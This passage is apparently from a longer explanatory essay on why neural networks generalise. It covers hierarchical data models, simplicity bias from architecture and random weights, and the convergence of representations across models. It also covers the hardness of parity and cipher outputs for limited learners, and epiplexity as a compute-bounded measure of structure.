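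Complicated things in the world also arise from simpler ones in steps. In cosmology, for example, about ten numbers describing the early universe determine a spectrum of about 10⁴ numbers, which leads to a pattern of radiation with 10⁸, then to sky maps with 10⁹, and finally to 10¹² telescope measurements. Each step follows a fairly short rule, so the whole process has a short description despite its enormous output. Lin and colleagues prove that an observer can work backwards one step at a time without losing any more information about the starting point. They also show why it helps for a network to work in steps. A network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2²⁰ neurons, or about a million, to multiply 20 numbers. A deeper network can multiply them in pairs, using four neurons for each of the 19 multiplications and a few more to carry numbers forward.

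Lin and colleagues admit that simple laws can produce messy data. If observers miss some of the variables, or see them only after they have been scrambled, the simple polynomial usually disappears. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (November 2025) accepts that symmetry and locality are facts about the world, but objects that the functions worth explaining are those that find a dog in an array of pixels. A low polynomial degree doesn't explain how networks learn those functions. The build-up in levels is a better candidate, because it links pixels to dogs through edges, textures and legs.

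*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016) offers an alternative to the explanation from physics. Perhaps brains are wired to combine nearby signals, and local methods are merely good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. The datasets would then again be selected, this time by evolution. Both explanations can be partly right, since local wiring would not have helped our ancestors if nearby things had been unrelated.

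### Data built in levels

Theorists study how data builds up in levels by using artificial data whose rules they know completely. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes one example, the Random Hierarchy Model. In this model, a label expands into a few symbols, each of these expands into a few more, and so on, much as a sentence expands into phrases and then words. Each expansion follows a rule picked at random from several. The learner receives only the label and the final row of symbols.

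Suppose there are eight labels, eight symbols, and eight rules for replacing each symbol with a pair of symbols, and the expansion has three levels. The bottom row then has eight symbols, so there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible rows. A formula in Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, implies that a deep network needs about 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples to learn the labels. Theorists conjecture that a shallow network would need on the order of 8⁸ examples, as many as there are possible rows.

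A deep network can learn from so few examples because some pairs are synonyms. If two pairs come from the same hidden symbol, swapping one for the other never affects the label, so both have the same correlation with it. With enough examples, the network can group such pairs together, which leaves the same kind of problem with a row half as long. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved that this works for a deep network trained one layer at a time, with roughly the predicted number of examples. The proof is for a network whose layers match the levels of the data and which is given the number of symbols in each group. The claim about shallow networks is still unproved.

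In this example every row is equally likely, so the rows can't be compressed, and the first seven symbols don't help predict the eighth. Yet about 4,000 examples are enough to learn the labels. As with the box of gas, whether data have structure depends on the question. If each symbol had four rules instead of eight, half of the 64 possible pairs would never occur, and the rows would be partly predictable too.

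*Position* (2025), a paper on what a theory of deep learning must include, proves that every efficiently computable function breaks down into a manageable number of steps that each depend on only a few variables. The proof translates the computation into a circuit of simple logic gates. This also applies to encryption, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, so a function made of small parts can still be infeasible to learn. In the Random Hierarchy Model, learning works because the lowest-level parts correlate with the label, which gives the network a place to start.

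### Predicting how fast language models learn

Real features differ greatly in frequency, as words do. When Cagnetta and colleagues gave the rules of the Random Hierarchy Model similarly uneven frequencies, the error in predicting labels fell gradually with more data instead of suddenly. If the second most common rule is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth, and so on, the error eventually halves each time the data quadruple. In next-symbol prediction, the long-run rate of improvement depended on the levels of the hierarchy, not on these frequencies.

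Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) moved from artificial data to real text in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measured two properties of text, using tokens (words or pieces of words) as the unit. The first is the uncertainty about the next token after a reader has seen the n tokens before it. This uncertainty falls towards a floor as n grows, and the part above the floor shrinks like n^−γ. The second is the correlation between two tokens that are n tokens apart, which shrinks like n^−β.

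With P tokens of training text, random noise in a measured correlation is about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent γ/(2β) | Extra text needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
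| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 136 times as much |

Networks the researchers trained from scratch improved at rates consistent with both predictions. The researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models, so the test isn't fully independent of neural networks, although models of quite different designs gave similar values. The test also covers correlations over only a few tens of tokens, while current models can process hundreds of thousands. Over those short distances, two very different kinds of text follow the same formula with different numbers.

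### Simple separately or simple together

Two problems can both be simple and have nothing else in common. One rule might label passengers by whether they are over 40, and another might label numbers by whether their binary form has an even number of 1s. Each rule fits in a line of code, but knowing one doesn't help you find the other.

Compression can measure how much structure two datasets share. Suppose each dataset shrinks from 100,000 bits to 10,000. If the shortest program that produces both is about 20,000 bits long, they share almost nothing. If it is 12,000 bits long, they have about 8,000 bits in common. Goldblum and colleagues compressed their datasets one at a time, so their results show that each dataset is simple but don't measure this overlap. The only thing their compressed files clearly share is the few kilobytes of code for the network and decompressor.

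A learner that generally prefers simple rules would benefit if each subject had simple rules of its own, but it would have to discover each subject's rules from scratch. Patterns shared across subjects would let it learn later subjects from less data.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation. If networks trained on different kinds of data arrive at similar representations, those data probably have patterns in common. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that such networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. In one test, they took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours, meaning the pictures with the most similar representations in a vision model. They did the same for the captions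 with a language model and counted how many neighbours matched. Stronger language models had more neighbours in common with vision models.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, found evidence of convergence in 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models read a molecule as a string of letters and others as positions of atoms in space, yet both kinds represented small molecules in similar ways. The better a model predicted a material's energy, the closer its representations were to those of the best model. But on structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, which shows that models can also agree because they miss the same things.

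Other tests weakened the original evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

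Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement between vision and language models about neighbours is coarse. With only 1,024 candidates, two models may agree on the closest match to a picture because no better match is available. With 15 million, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car at the same angle, while a language model might match its caption with one about the same make. The share of matching neighbours fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent, which is still about 12,000 times what chance would give. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still shared 35 to 62 per cent of their neighbours under the same kind of expansion. The agreement between vision and language models held steady when neighbourhoods grew in proportion to the collection, which suggests that pictures and text share broad categories but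 arrange the details differently.

Part of the similarity may come from the models' shared design rather than the data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity between language models of 0.864 before any training and 0.612 after it. Gröger and colleagues found the measure used in this comparison unreliable without correction, so the exact figures are uncertain. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that convergence would not establish a single underlying reality. Pictures and captions on the web both record what people chose to photograph and describe, so agreement between them may reflect human categories as much as those that exist in the world.

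### Opponents who remove patterns

In some problems, other people work to make the data unpredictable. Lin and colleagues mention cryptography, where the output is meant to look random so that anyone searching for patterns will fail. A simpler case is a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A player with a habit will lose to someone who notices it, so a careful player tosses the coin. No method can then predict the result better than chance. The no-free-lunch theorem's even weighting is accurate here because the player has deliberately made every sequence of heads and tails equally likely.

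In markets, traders remove patterns by using them. If a share now at $100 reliably rose to $102 every Monday, people would buy it on Friday, and their buying would push up Friday's price until little of the gap was left. Similarly, once a spam filter blocks messages that contain a certain word, spammers misspell it. Tests on stored datasets, like those of Goldblum and colleagues, cannot detect this kind of difficulty, because an archive of old spam may still compress very well after its patterns have stopped holding for new spam.

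Opponents seldom remove every pattern, because they would lose something by doing so. A spammer still has to tell people what to buy and how to pay. Traders leave a price gap alone if it is smaller than the cost of trading on it. The amount of structure left in a contest therefore depends on the opponents' resources, and a learner's success depends partly on whether it finds new patterns faster than its opponents can remove them.

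## Whether neural networks prefer simple functions

Many real datasets have short descriptions, but a learner benefits from this only if it tends to choose simple rules over complicated ones that fit equally well. Common neural network designs tend to choose simple rules without being programmed to. But this tendency depends on particular design choices, and it hurts performance on some tasks.

### The puzzle of random labels

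A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training usually means gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the errors on the training examples.

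Large networks often have more weights than training examples, and in 2017 Zhang and colleagues showed that such networks can fit even random labels. Suppose a network is trained on 1,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs. If the labels are correct, it can learn all of them and will usually do well on new photographs too. If coin flips decided the labels, it can still learn all 1,000, but it will label only about half of new photographs correctly. It fits the training data perfectly in both cases, so that fit cannot explain its success on new photographs.

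Classical learning theory attributes such success to limits on the set of rules a learner can choose from. That explanation fails for a network that can fit any labels. Such a network must somehow tend to learn the few rules that both fit its training data and work on new cases.

### Most settings of the weights compute simple functions

One proposed answer, from *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017), is that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy a far larger volume than those that do not. Training would therefore nearly always start close to a setting that generalises well.

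A single neuron shows how simple functions can account for most of the possible settings. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, where w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1. There are 27 settings and 16 possible functions, since each of the four input combinations can produce a yes or a no. "Always no" accounts for 12 of the settings and "always yes" for 4. Eleven other functions have one setting each, and three have none. A random setting therefore gives a constant output 59 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a function picked at random from the 16.

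*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports the same unevenness in a ten-layer network with seven yes/no inputs. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have turned up twice.

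To measure a function's complexity, they listed its 128 answers in a fixed order and applied a Lempel-Ziv method, which counts new patterns as it scans the list. Many file compressors use this kind of method. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity K rose, much as in a simplicity prior.

How quickly the probability falls with complexity matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the growth in number cancels the fall in probability, and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 120 are together 1,024 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. A slightly weaker preference for simplicity can therefore mean that a learner gets almost only complicated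 functions.

### What happens when the preference weakens

Earlier studies could not vary networks' preference for simple functions much, so some other property of the networks might have produced their success. Mingard and colleagues varied it by using tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and changing the spread of the bell curve from which they drew the initial weights. When the spread is large, a small change in the input can change the output erratically, and complicated functions become more common.

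The experiments compared spreads of 1 and 8. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the number of functions, which grows with complexity.

The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with the weaker preference for simple functions made many more errors. On very complicated targets, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target. The network with a spread of 1 typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the other typically learned a more complicated one.

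Changing the spread might also have affected training in other ways. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without training any network. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has a chance of 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. They multiplied such chances by the probabilities from random weights to forecast how complicated the learned functions would be. The forecast closely matched the trained networks for three targets and several sizes of training set, which suggests that training added little in this small system.

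The pattern also appeared with photographs and handwritten digits. Networks with more widely spread weights made more errors on new images, and the difference shrank when the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with wrong ones. But nobody can list all the functions of an image, so the researchers could not repeat the forecast there. Mingard and colleagues also present their result as explaining only why large networks generalise at all, not why one good network beats another.

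### Wide networks that copy narrow ones

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) explains the unevenness by redundancy. Suppose a narrow network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. A wider network computes the same function if a few of its neurons have the teacher's weights and the others don't affect its output. The weights leading into those other neurons can then take any values, so a vast number of settings compute the teacher's function. The narrower the teacher, the more such settings there are.

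For example, a student with ten inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has 11,000 weights. Suppose each weight can take four values, including zero. The student computes the same function as a teacher with five hidden neurons if 50 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights have the right values, which are zero for 995 of the outgoing weights. The remaining 9,950 weights can take any value. A random student therefore computes the teacher's function with a probability of at least 4⁻¹⁰⁵⁰, which is tiny but far larger than the 4⁻¹¹⁰⁰⁰ probability of any single setting of all 11,000 weights.

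Now imagine a learner that draws random students until one fits all the training examples. It will draw about 4¹⁰⁵⁰ at most, on average, before it reaches a copy of the teacher, so in effect it chooses from a list of about that length. A student that is wrong on at least a tenth of inputs fits N examples by luck with a probability of at most 0.9ᴺ. Once N is large enough, the list is unlikely to contain any such student that fits. The general formula is that

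N > (−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε

examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where p is the chance that a random student matches the teacher. Here, about 14,700 examples give a 95 per cent chance of an error below 10 per cent. A standard bound that counts all 11,000 weights would require about 152,500.

The theorem assumes that a narrow teacher exists, but nobody knows whether one does for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small the teacher would have to be to account for the error of ResNet-50, an image network that gets about 25 per cent of ImageNet photographs wrong. The formula gives that error if a perfect teacher exists with a twentieth as many channels in each layer as ResNet-50, or about 159,000 weights in total. A network of that size could still compute very complicated functions, so the requirement is not absurd.

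For deep networks, the 2024 proof also required correct labels and weights that could take only a limited number of values. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removed both restrictions. If a network of width w and depth d can compute the right function, then a random network of width W and depth D that fits n correct examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and some constants. The guarantee is much weaker if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, because the limit on the error is then roughly that share multiplied by W. For a network 1,000 neurons wide with one wrong label in a hundred, the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

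### Random search in place of gradient descent

According to Buzaglo and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested such a learner by drawing random weights until a network fit the training data, and found that these networks did as well on new cases as networks trained by gradient descent. The method is impractical for more than a few dozen examples. If each network's answers were coin flips, fitting 32 yes/no labels would take about four billion draws, and every further label would double that number.

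In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with a different way of scoring errors, and random search still worked. It stopped working when they replaced the ordinary network with one they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. Generalisation therefore requires a suitable architecture, but it does not require gradient descent, at least on tiny problems.

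### Vision networks on tables, and language models on number sequences

Goldblum and colleagues tested the preference in larger networks. In the experiment in which convolutional networks learned from tables turned into pictures, they also calculated a limit on the error. With probability 1 − δ, a rule's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

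where K is the length in bits of the rule's self-delimiting description. For a description of 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) and 100,000 examples, the excess is at most 17 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence, and for a million examples about 5 points. For the reshaped tables, Goldblum and colleagues found that this limit was close to the error they actually measured. A short description thus accounted for most of the networks' success, and their design for photographs for very little. But the method compresses networks on purpose, so it shows that they can reach simple solutions, and says less about how often ordinary training would.

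To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from small formulas using addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produced it. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probabilities as their complexity rose. This preference for simple sequences was stronger in its largest version, with 175 billion weights, than in much smaller ones.

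GPT-3 could have learned the preference from its large body of training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested an untrained copy of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random weights. They had it generate sequences of ten tokens, choosing between two possible tokens each time, and counted a sequence as simple if it repeated a short pattern. It produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complicated ones. The trained version showed the same preference more strongly.

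The untrained model continued simple sequences better than chance, but over all 1,024 sequences it was right half the time, as Wolpert's theorem requires. However, the test measures only the model's tendency to repeat itself. A model with that tendency before training need not favour (2 + i) × i over an equally long formula for something else, so the two experiments do not establish the same preference.

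### Design choices that create the preference

To find out where the preference comes from, Teney and colleagues gave random weights to many small networks with two inputs and drew each network's output as a greyscale picture. They measured how much fine detail each picture contained and how well it compressed. Networks with ReLUs almost always produced smooth pictures, regardless of the number of layers or the size of the weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, more layers or larger weights made the pictures far more complicated.

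Other components also affected how complicated the pictures were. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept the pictures simple at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, removed the effect of large weights. Multiplying signals together, as language models do, made the pictures more complicated. Adding neurons to a layer had no effect. Similar changes to an untrained GPT-2 had much the same effect on how repetitive its output was.

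Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strengths of waves of many frequencies, without favouring any frequency. Its pictures looked like television static. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless on new cases, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorems for a learner with hardly any bias.

A preference for simple functions is therefore a feature of certain network designs, and most possible designs may lack it. Researchers kept ReLUs and residual connections because they worked well on real data, so networks suit that data partly as a result of decades of trial and error, largely on images.

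### Tasks on which the preference does harm

In one test, Teney and colleagues trained networks on clock arithmetic. The inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the training examples perfectly in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised in every version, once the researchers had tuned them towards more complicated functions. Others failed despite the tuning, so the right level of complexity does not guarantee generalisation.

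Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function from data. They defined the function by about 50 points joined by straight lines, repeatedly trained networks with it from fresh random weights, and adjusted the points to reduce errors on held-out examples. On four standard image datasets, the learned functions performed barely better than ReLUs. When the search began from a ReLU, it ended near a smooth variant that many networks already use.

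Learned activation functions brought larger gains on 16 tabular datasets. Ordinary networks generally did worse on these than decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes/no questions, and the learned functions closed the gap. Tables often contain sharp jumps (sales may differ greatly between a Saturday and a Sunday), and ReLU networks tend to smooth them over. The benefit varied, and on some tables a simple function was best.

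A single activation function learned from 22 arithmetic tasks raised average accuracy on them from 19.9 to 61.5 per cent. These comparisons somewhat favour the learned functions, because those functions were learned from data on the same tasks, but the results still show that ReLUs were not the best choice available.

A preference for simplicity can also cause errors when two rules fit the training data and the simpler one is not the one people want. In the 2024 experiments, pictures of handwritten digits came with a coloured band, and during training both the digit and the colour indicated the right answer. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour and failed when the researchers randomised it. Networks with an intermediate preference did best at reading the digits.

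In 2025 Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that paired a digit with a small photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks used only the digit, and their accuracy on the photographs alone was no better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. Networks with a different activation function used the photographs more, but with enough training they gradually went back to relying on the digits.

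*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues from such cases that if a problem has defeated engineers for decades, a trivial solution is unlikely to be right, so a learner should distrust one that seems to work. The paper proposes training a small, weak network first, since anything it can learn easily may be a shortcut. This advice can fail because some hard problems have simple answers. Nothing in the training data for the coloured digits marks colour as the wrong cue, so that information must come from someone who knows how the pictures will be used.

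### A simple function and a short program

Clock arithmetic has a very short program but is hard for ReLU networks, so simplicity for a network can differ greatly from simplicity in Kolmogorov's sense. The best activation functions for adding numbers on a clock resemble sine waves, which repeat at regular intervals as remainders do. The task is easy for networks built from such functions. A network's components therefore affect which functions are simple for it, much as the choice of programming language affects description length.

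The measurements are also cruder than the theory. Lempel-Ziv methods detect repeated patterns, so they would find almost nothing to compress in the digits of π, even though a short program can generate them. The relation that Mingard and colleagues use is only an upper limit on a function's probability, P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b), where a and b are constants. It prevents complicated functions from being common, but a simple function can still be rare.

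Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that networks come closer to minimising circuit size than program length. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations (AND, OR and NOT), and its size is the number of operations. Circuit size reflects the amount of computation as well as the length of the description. A program that repeats one step a billion times can be three lines long, but a circuit that carries out the steps directly needs new operations for each repetition.

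Jacot measures the complexity of a residual network roughly by multiplying the size of each weight by how strongly the output depends on it, then adding up the results. If the total is small, one can delete most of the connections without changing the output much, and a fairly small circuit can approximate what remains. He also proves that, conversely, one can turn a small circuit into a residual network of low complexity.

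The two results do not quite match. Translating a circuit into a network and back can square its size, so if the smallest adequate circuit has 1,000 operations, minimising the network's complexity guarantees only a circuit with about a million. The measure also penalises sudden jumps, which a circuit can produce with almost no extra operations. This is consistent with the difficulty ReLU networks have with tabular data.

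Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is hard, and no known method is much better than trying every circuit. A theorem by Jacot suggests a way around this. It shows that if halving the error for each of several functions requires a circuit more than four times as large, then their average is, up to a constant factor, no harder to compute than the functions themselves. This property is called convexity, and gradient descent can often solve convex problems easily by moving steadily downhill. Jacot has not proved that gradient descent finds small circuits, and names that as a goal for later work.

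The difference between programs and circuits also helps explain which problems are hard for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot run even a short program if the program needs too many steps before producing that token. Goldblum and colleagues cite tests from 2022 and 2024 in which transformers failed on simple problems with a recursive structure, or learned shortcuts that failed on new cases. A transformer can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, but its limited context still restricts how much.

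Ebtekar and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they call their evidence preliminary. The results on clock arithmetic and recursion do not refute this, since they come from small networks or from single passes through a model. But they do show that a preference for smooth or repetitive functions, which most of the experiments measured, is very different from a preference for short programs.

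### Architecture, training method and pretraining data

The experiments with random weights suggest that architecture is the main source of the preference for simple functions in small networks. Many theorists have credited gradient descent instead. Madhow and Wang list proofs that, with particular ways of scoring errors, gradient descent favours solutions with small weights or a wide margin between classes. Both could contribute, since the training method can strengthen a preference that the architecture already creates.

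Some evidence suggests that training plays a limited part. Goldblum and colleagues point out that networks generalise well even when gradient descent uses all the data at every step. Using a random batch of examples at each step, as is normal, adds only a small gain, although one theory was that this randomness steers networks towards good solutions. Teney and colleagues took an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complicated one, and it did not end with a complicated solution.

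Training matters more for what networks learn to detect. Mingard and colleagues accept that gradient descent probably lets networks develop useful features, such as detectors for edges or parts of words, and that these features help them outperform other methods on large datasets. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases of this kind, beyond the simplicity preference networks have before training.

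Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, is a third possible source of the preference. The only direct comparison here is between untrained and trained GPT-2, and training strengthened a preference that was already present. This is not enough to estimate how much of a current model's preference comes from text, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the test covered only repeated patterns. Researchers might be able to settle the matter by training several architectures on the same text, and one architecture on several kinds of text, then comparing how each set of models fills in new sequences.

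Indirect evidence comes from designers removing built-in assumptions as datasets grow. Ebtekar and colleagues note that convolutional networks have largely given way to designs that assume less about images. A model with weaker assumptions has to get more of its bias from data. But Teney and colleagues cite work in which Zhong and Andreas left a transformer's internal weights random and trained only its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. The model could still learn complex tasks, so the architecture provided a good deal of what it needed before any training on text.

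The architecture's general preference for simplicity probably makes it possible to learn from text at all, but the text supplies most of the information behind the trained model's predictions. An untrained GPT-2 given the words "The capital of France is" has no information that points to "Paris", however strongly it favours simple sequences. Pretraining gives the model a vast stock of facts and patterns, so a continuation that needed a long description before training now needs only a short one.

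## Whether a learner with limited computing power can use the structure

A preference for simple rules helps a learner only if it can find the simple rule behind its data. Some data have very short descriptions that no computer could find within the age of the universe. A real learner therefore needs usable structure, a pattern that lets it beat chance with realistic amounts of data and computing power, and even extremely compressible data can lack such a pattern.

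### A short program with unpredictable output

Encryption gives the clearest example. AES, the most widely used block cipher, uses a secret key, here 128 bits long, to scramble blocks of 128 bits. Encrypting the numbers from 1 to 7,812,500 with a randomly chosen key produces a string of a billion bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine-learning library JAX makes its random numbers this way, with a different cipher. A program that produces the billion-bit string, including the key, fits easily into ten kilobytes, so the string's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 80,000 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of its length.

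Without the key, no known practical method predicts the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss, even given the rest of the program and all the earlier bits. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would work, but a computer that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 11 trillion years. Solomonoff induction, which requires unlimited computing power, would lose at most about 80,000 bits on the whole string, while a feasible learner would lose about a billion. The digits of π are different because they involve no secret, so anyone who recognises them can compute the rest.

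No one has proved that AES is secure, but the belief that it is has been well tested. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack that the company's researchers found with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson notes that the attack covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling and poses no threat to AES. He suggests that the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be more significant than the attack it found.

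Theorists study the same question for whole families of functions whose inputs can grow. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. If one-way functions exist, so do generators whose output no fast method can predict. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist but have no proof.

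If one-way functions did not exist, prediction would be much easier. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states a theorem from 1990 that universal extrapolation is feasible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. Universal extrapolation means taking the output of any fast random process and picking, with roughly the right probabilities, coin tosses that could have produced it. Someone who could do this could predict a sequence by picking a likely cause of the digits so far and running the process forwards from there. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) cites a proof that, without one-way functions, any sequence from a fast process is learnable. Conversely, a fast learner for all such sequences would break every cipher that relies on a short key.

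Recognising that data are simple is much of the difficulty. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that universal extrapolation is infeasible exactly when the length of the shortest program that quickly produces a string is hard to compute for typical strings. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how anyone who could estimate that length efficiently could also predict efficiently.

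### Parity functions

No known method can learn a cipher, but some other simple functions, such as parity functions, are hard only for the usual way of training neural networks. A parity function depends on some of its inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of those are 1. With 100 inputs, a learner has to work out which of them matter from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁰. Each labelled example gives an equation about the unknown choice, and Gaussian elimination, which solves simultaneous equations by subtracting one from another, finds the answer in a fraction of a second. With 110 random examples, the equations have a single solution more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

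Gradient descent needs partial progress to reduce the error, but a partly correct solution to a parity problem does no better than guessing. If 50 inputs matter and a learner has found 49 of them, its answers are still right only half the time, because the missing input reverses the correct answer in half of all cases.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent fails to learn a fixed parity under certain conditions. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, its weights start at random values from a bell curve, and random noise is added at each training step. The inputs are uniformly random, and the score is the correlation between the network's output and the label. A network with one more neuron than the number of relevant inputs can compute the parity exactly, but training leaves the score extremely close to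 zero unless the number of steps or neurons, or some other setting, grows exponentially with the number of relevant inputs.

The standard earlier proofs showed only that every algorithm of a certain kind fails on some parity. In 2022 Abbe and Boix-Adsera proved, under other assumptions, that training fails on certain specific parities, such as those of half the inputs, but their result did not cover the parity of all the inputs. Shoshani and Shamir's proof covers any specific parity with enough relevant inputs, including that one. But its constants are loose. For 1,000 neurons, a million steps and noise with a standard deviation of 1, it applies only to parities of about 2,200 inputs or more, while in experiments training fails on much smaller ones.

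Training can succeed if few inputs matter. If 3 inputs out of 100 matter, there are only 161,700 possible sets. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a variant of gradient descent learns a parity of k inputs out of d from roughly dᵏ⁻¹ examples, or about 10,000 in this case. Each further relevant input multiplies the number of examples by 100. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why large improvements are unlikely. Any method that learns only from approximate averages over examples, as gradient descent does when its gradients are imprecise, can hardly do better than trying every possible set of inputs.

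The starting weights also matter. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) argues that a network can learn parity if someone sets its initial weights carefully. Shoshani and Shamir call such constructions contrived, because they make the network imitate a general computer that runs Gaussian elimination. An AI system that recognised the problem could instead write a program for Gaussian elimination. Gaussian elimination would fail if a few labels were wrong, because a single false equation can make the whole solution wrong. Researchers believe that learning parity from data with some wrong labels is hard for every method, even when the parity depends on only a few inputs.

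### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Kolmogorov complexity treats the billion encrypted bits as simple, although to any real learner they are noise. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure called epiplexity, which depends on the learner's computing power. They describe data in two parts: a program that assigns probabilities, and a code that uses those probabilities to store the data. Only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. Among these, P* is the program P that minimises

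|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average length of the code for the data X. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, the length of the best program. The average length of the code that goes with it is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity thus measures the structure in the data, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, a program that treats the coin as fair might be 100 bits long and need another million bits to encode the tosses. A program that states the bias might be 110 bits long and need only about 469,000 more. If no other program gives a smaller total, the epiplexity is 110 bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 469,000 bits, so there is very little to learn from the tosses even though the coin has a strong pattern.

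Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator with a random key has time-bounded entropy of almost its full length and epiplexity close to a small constant. Here the time limit allows any program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. To an observer with this limit, a billion bits from a 128-bit key would contain about a billion bits of noise and almost no structure.

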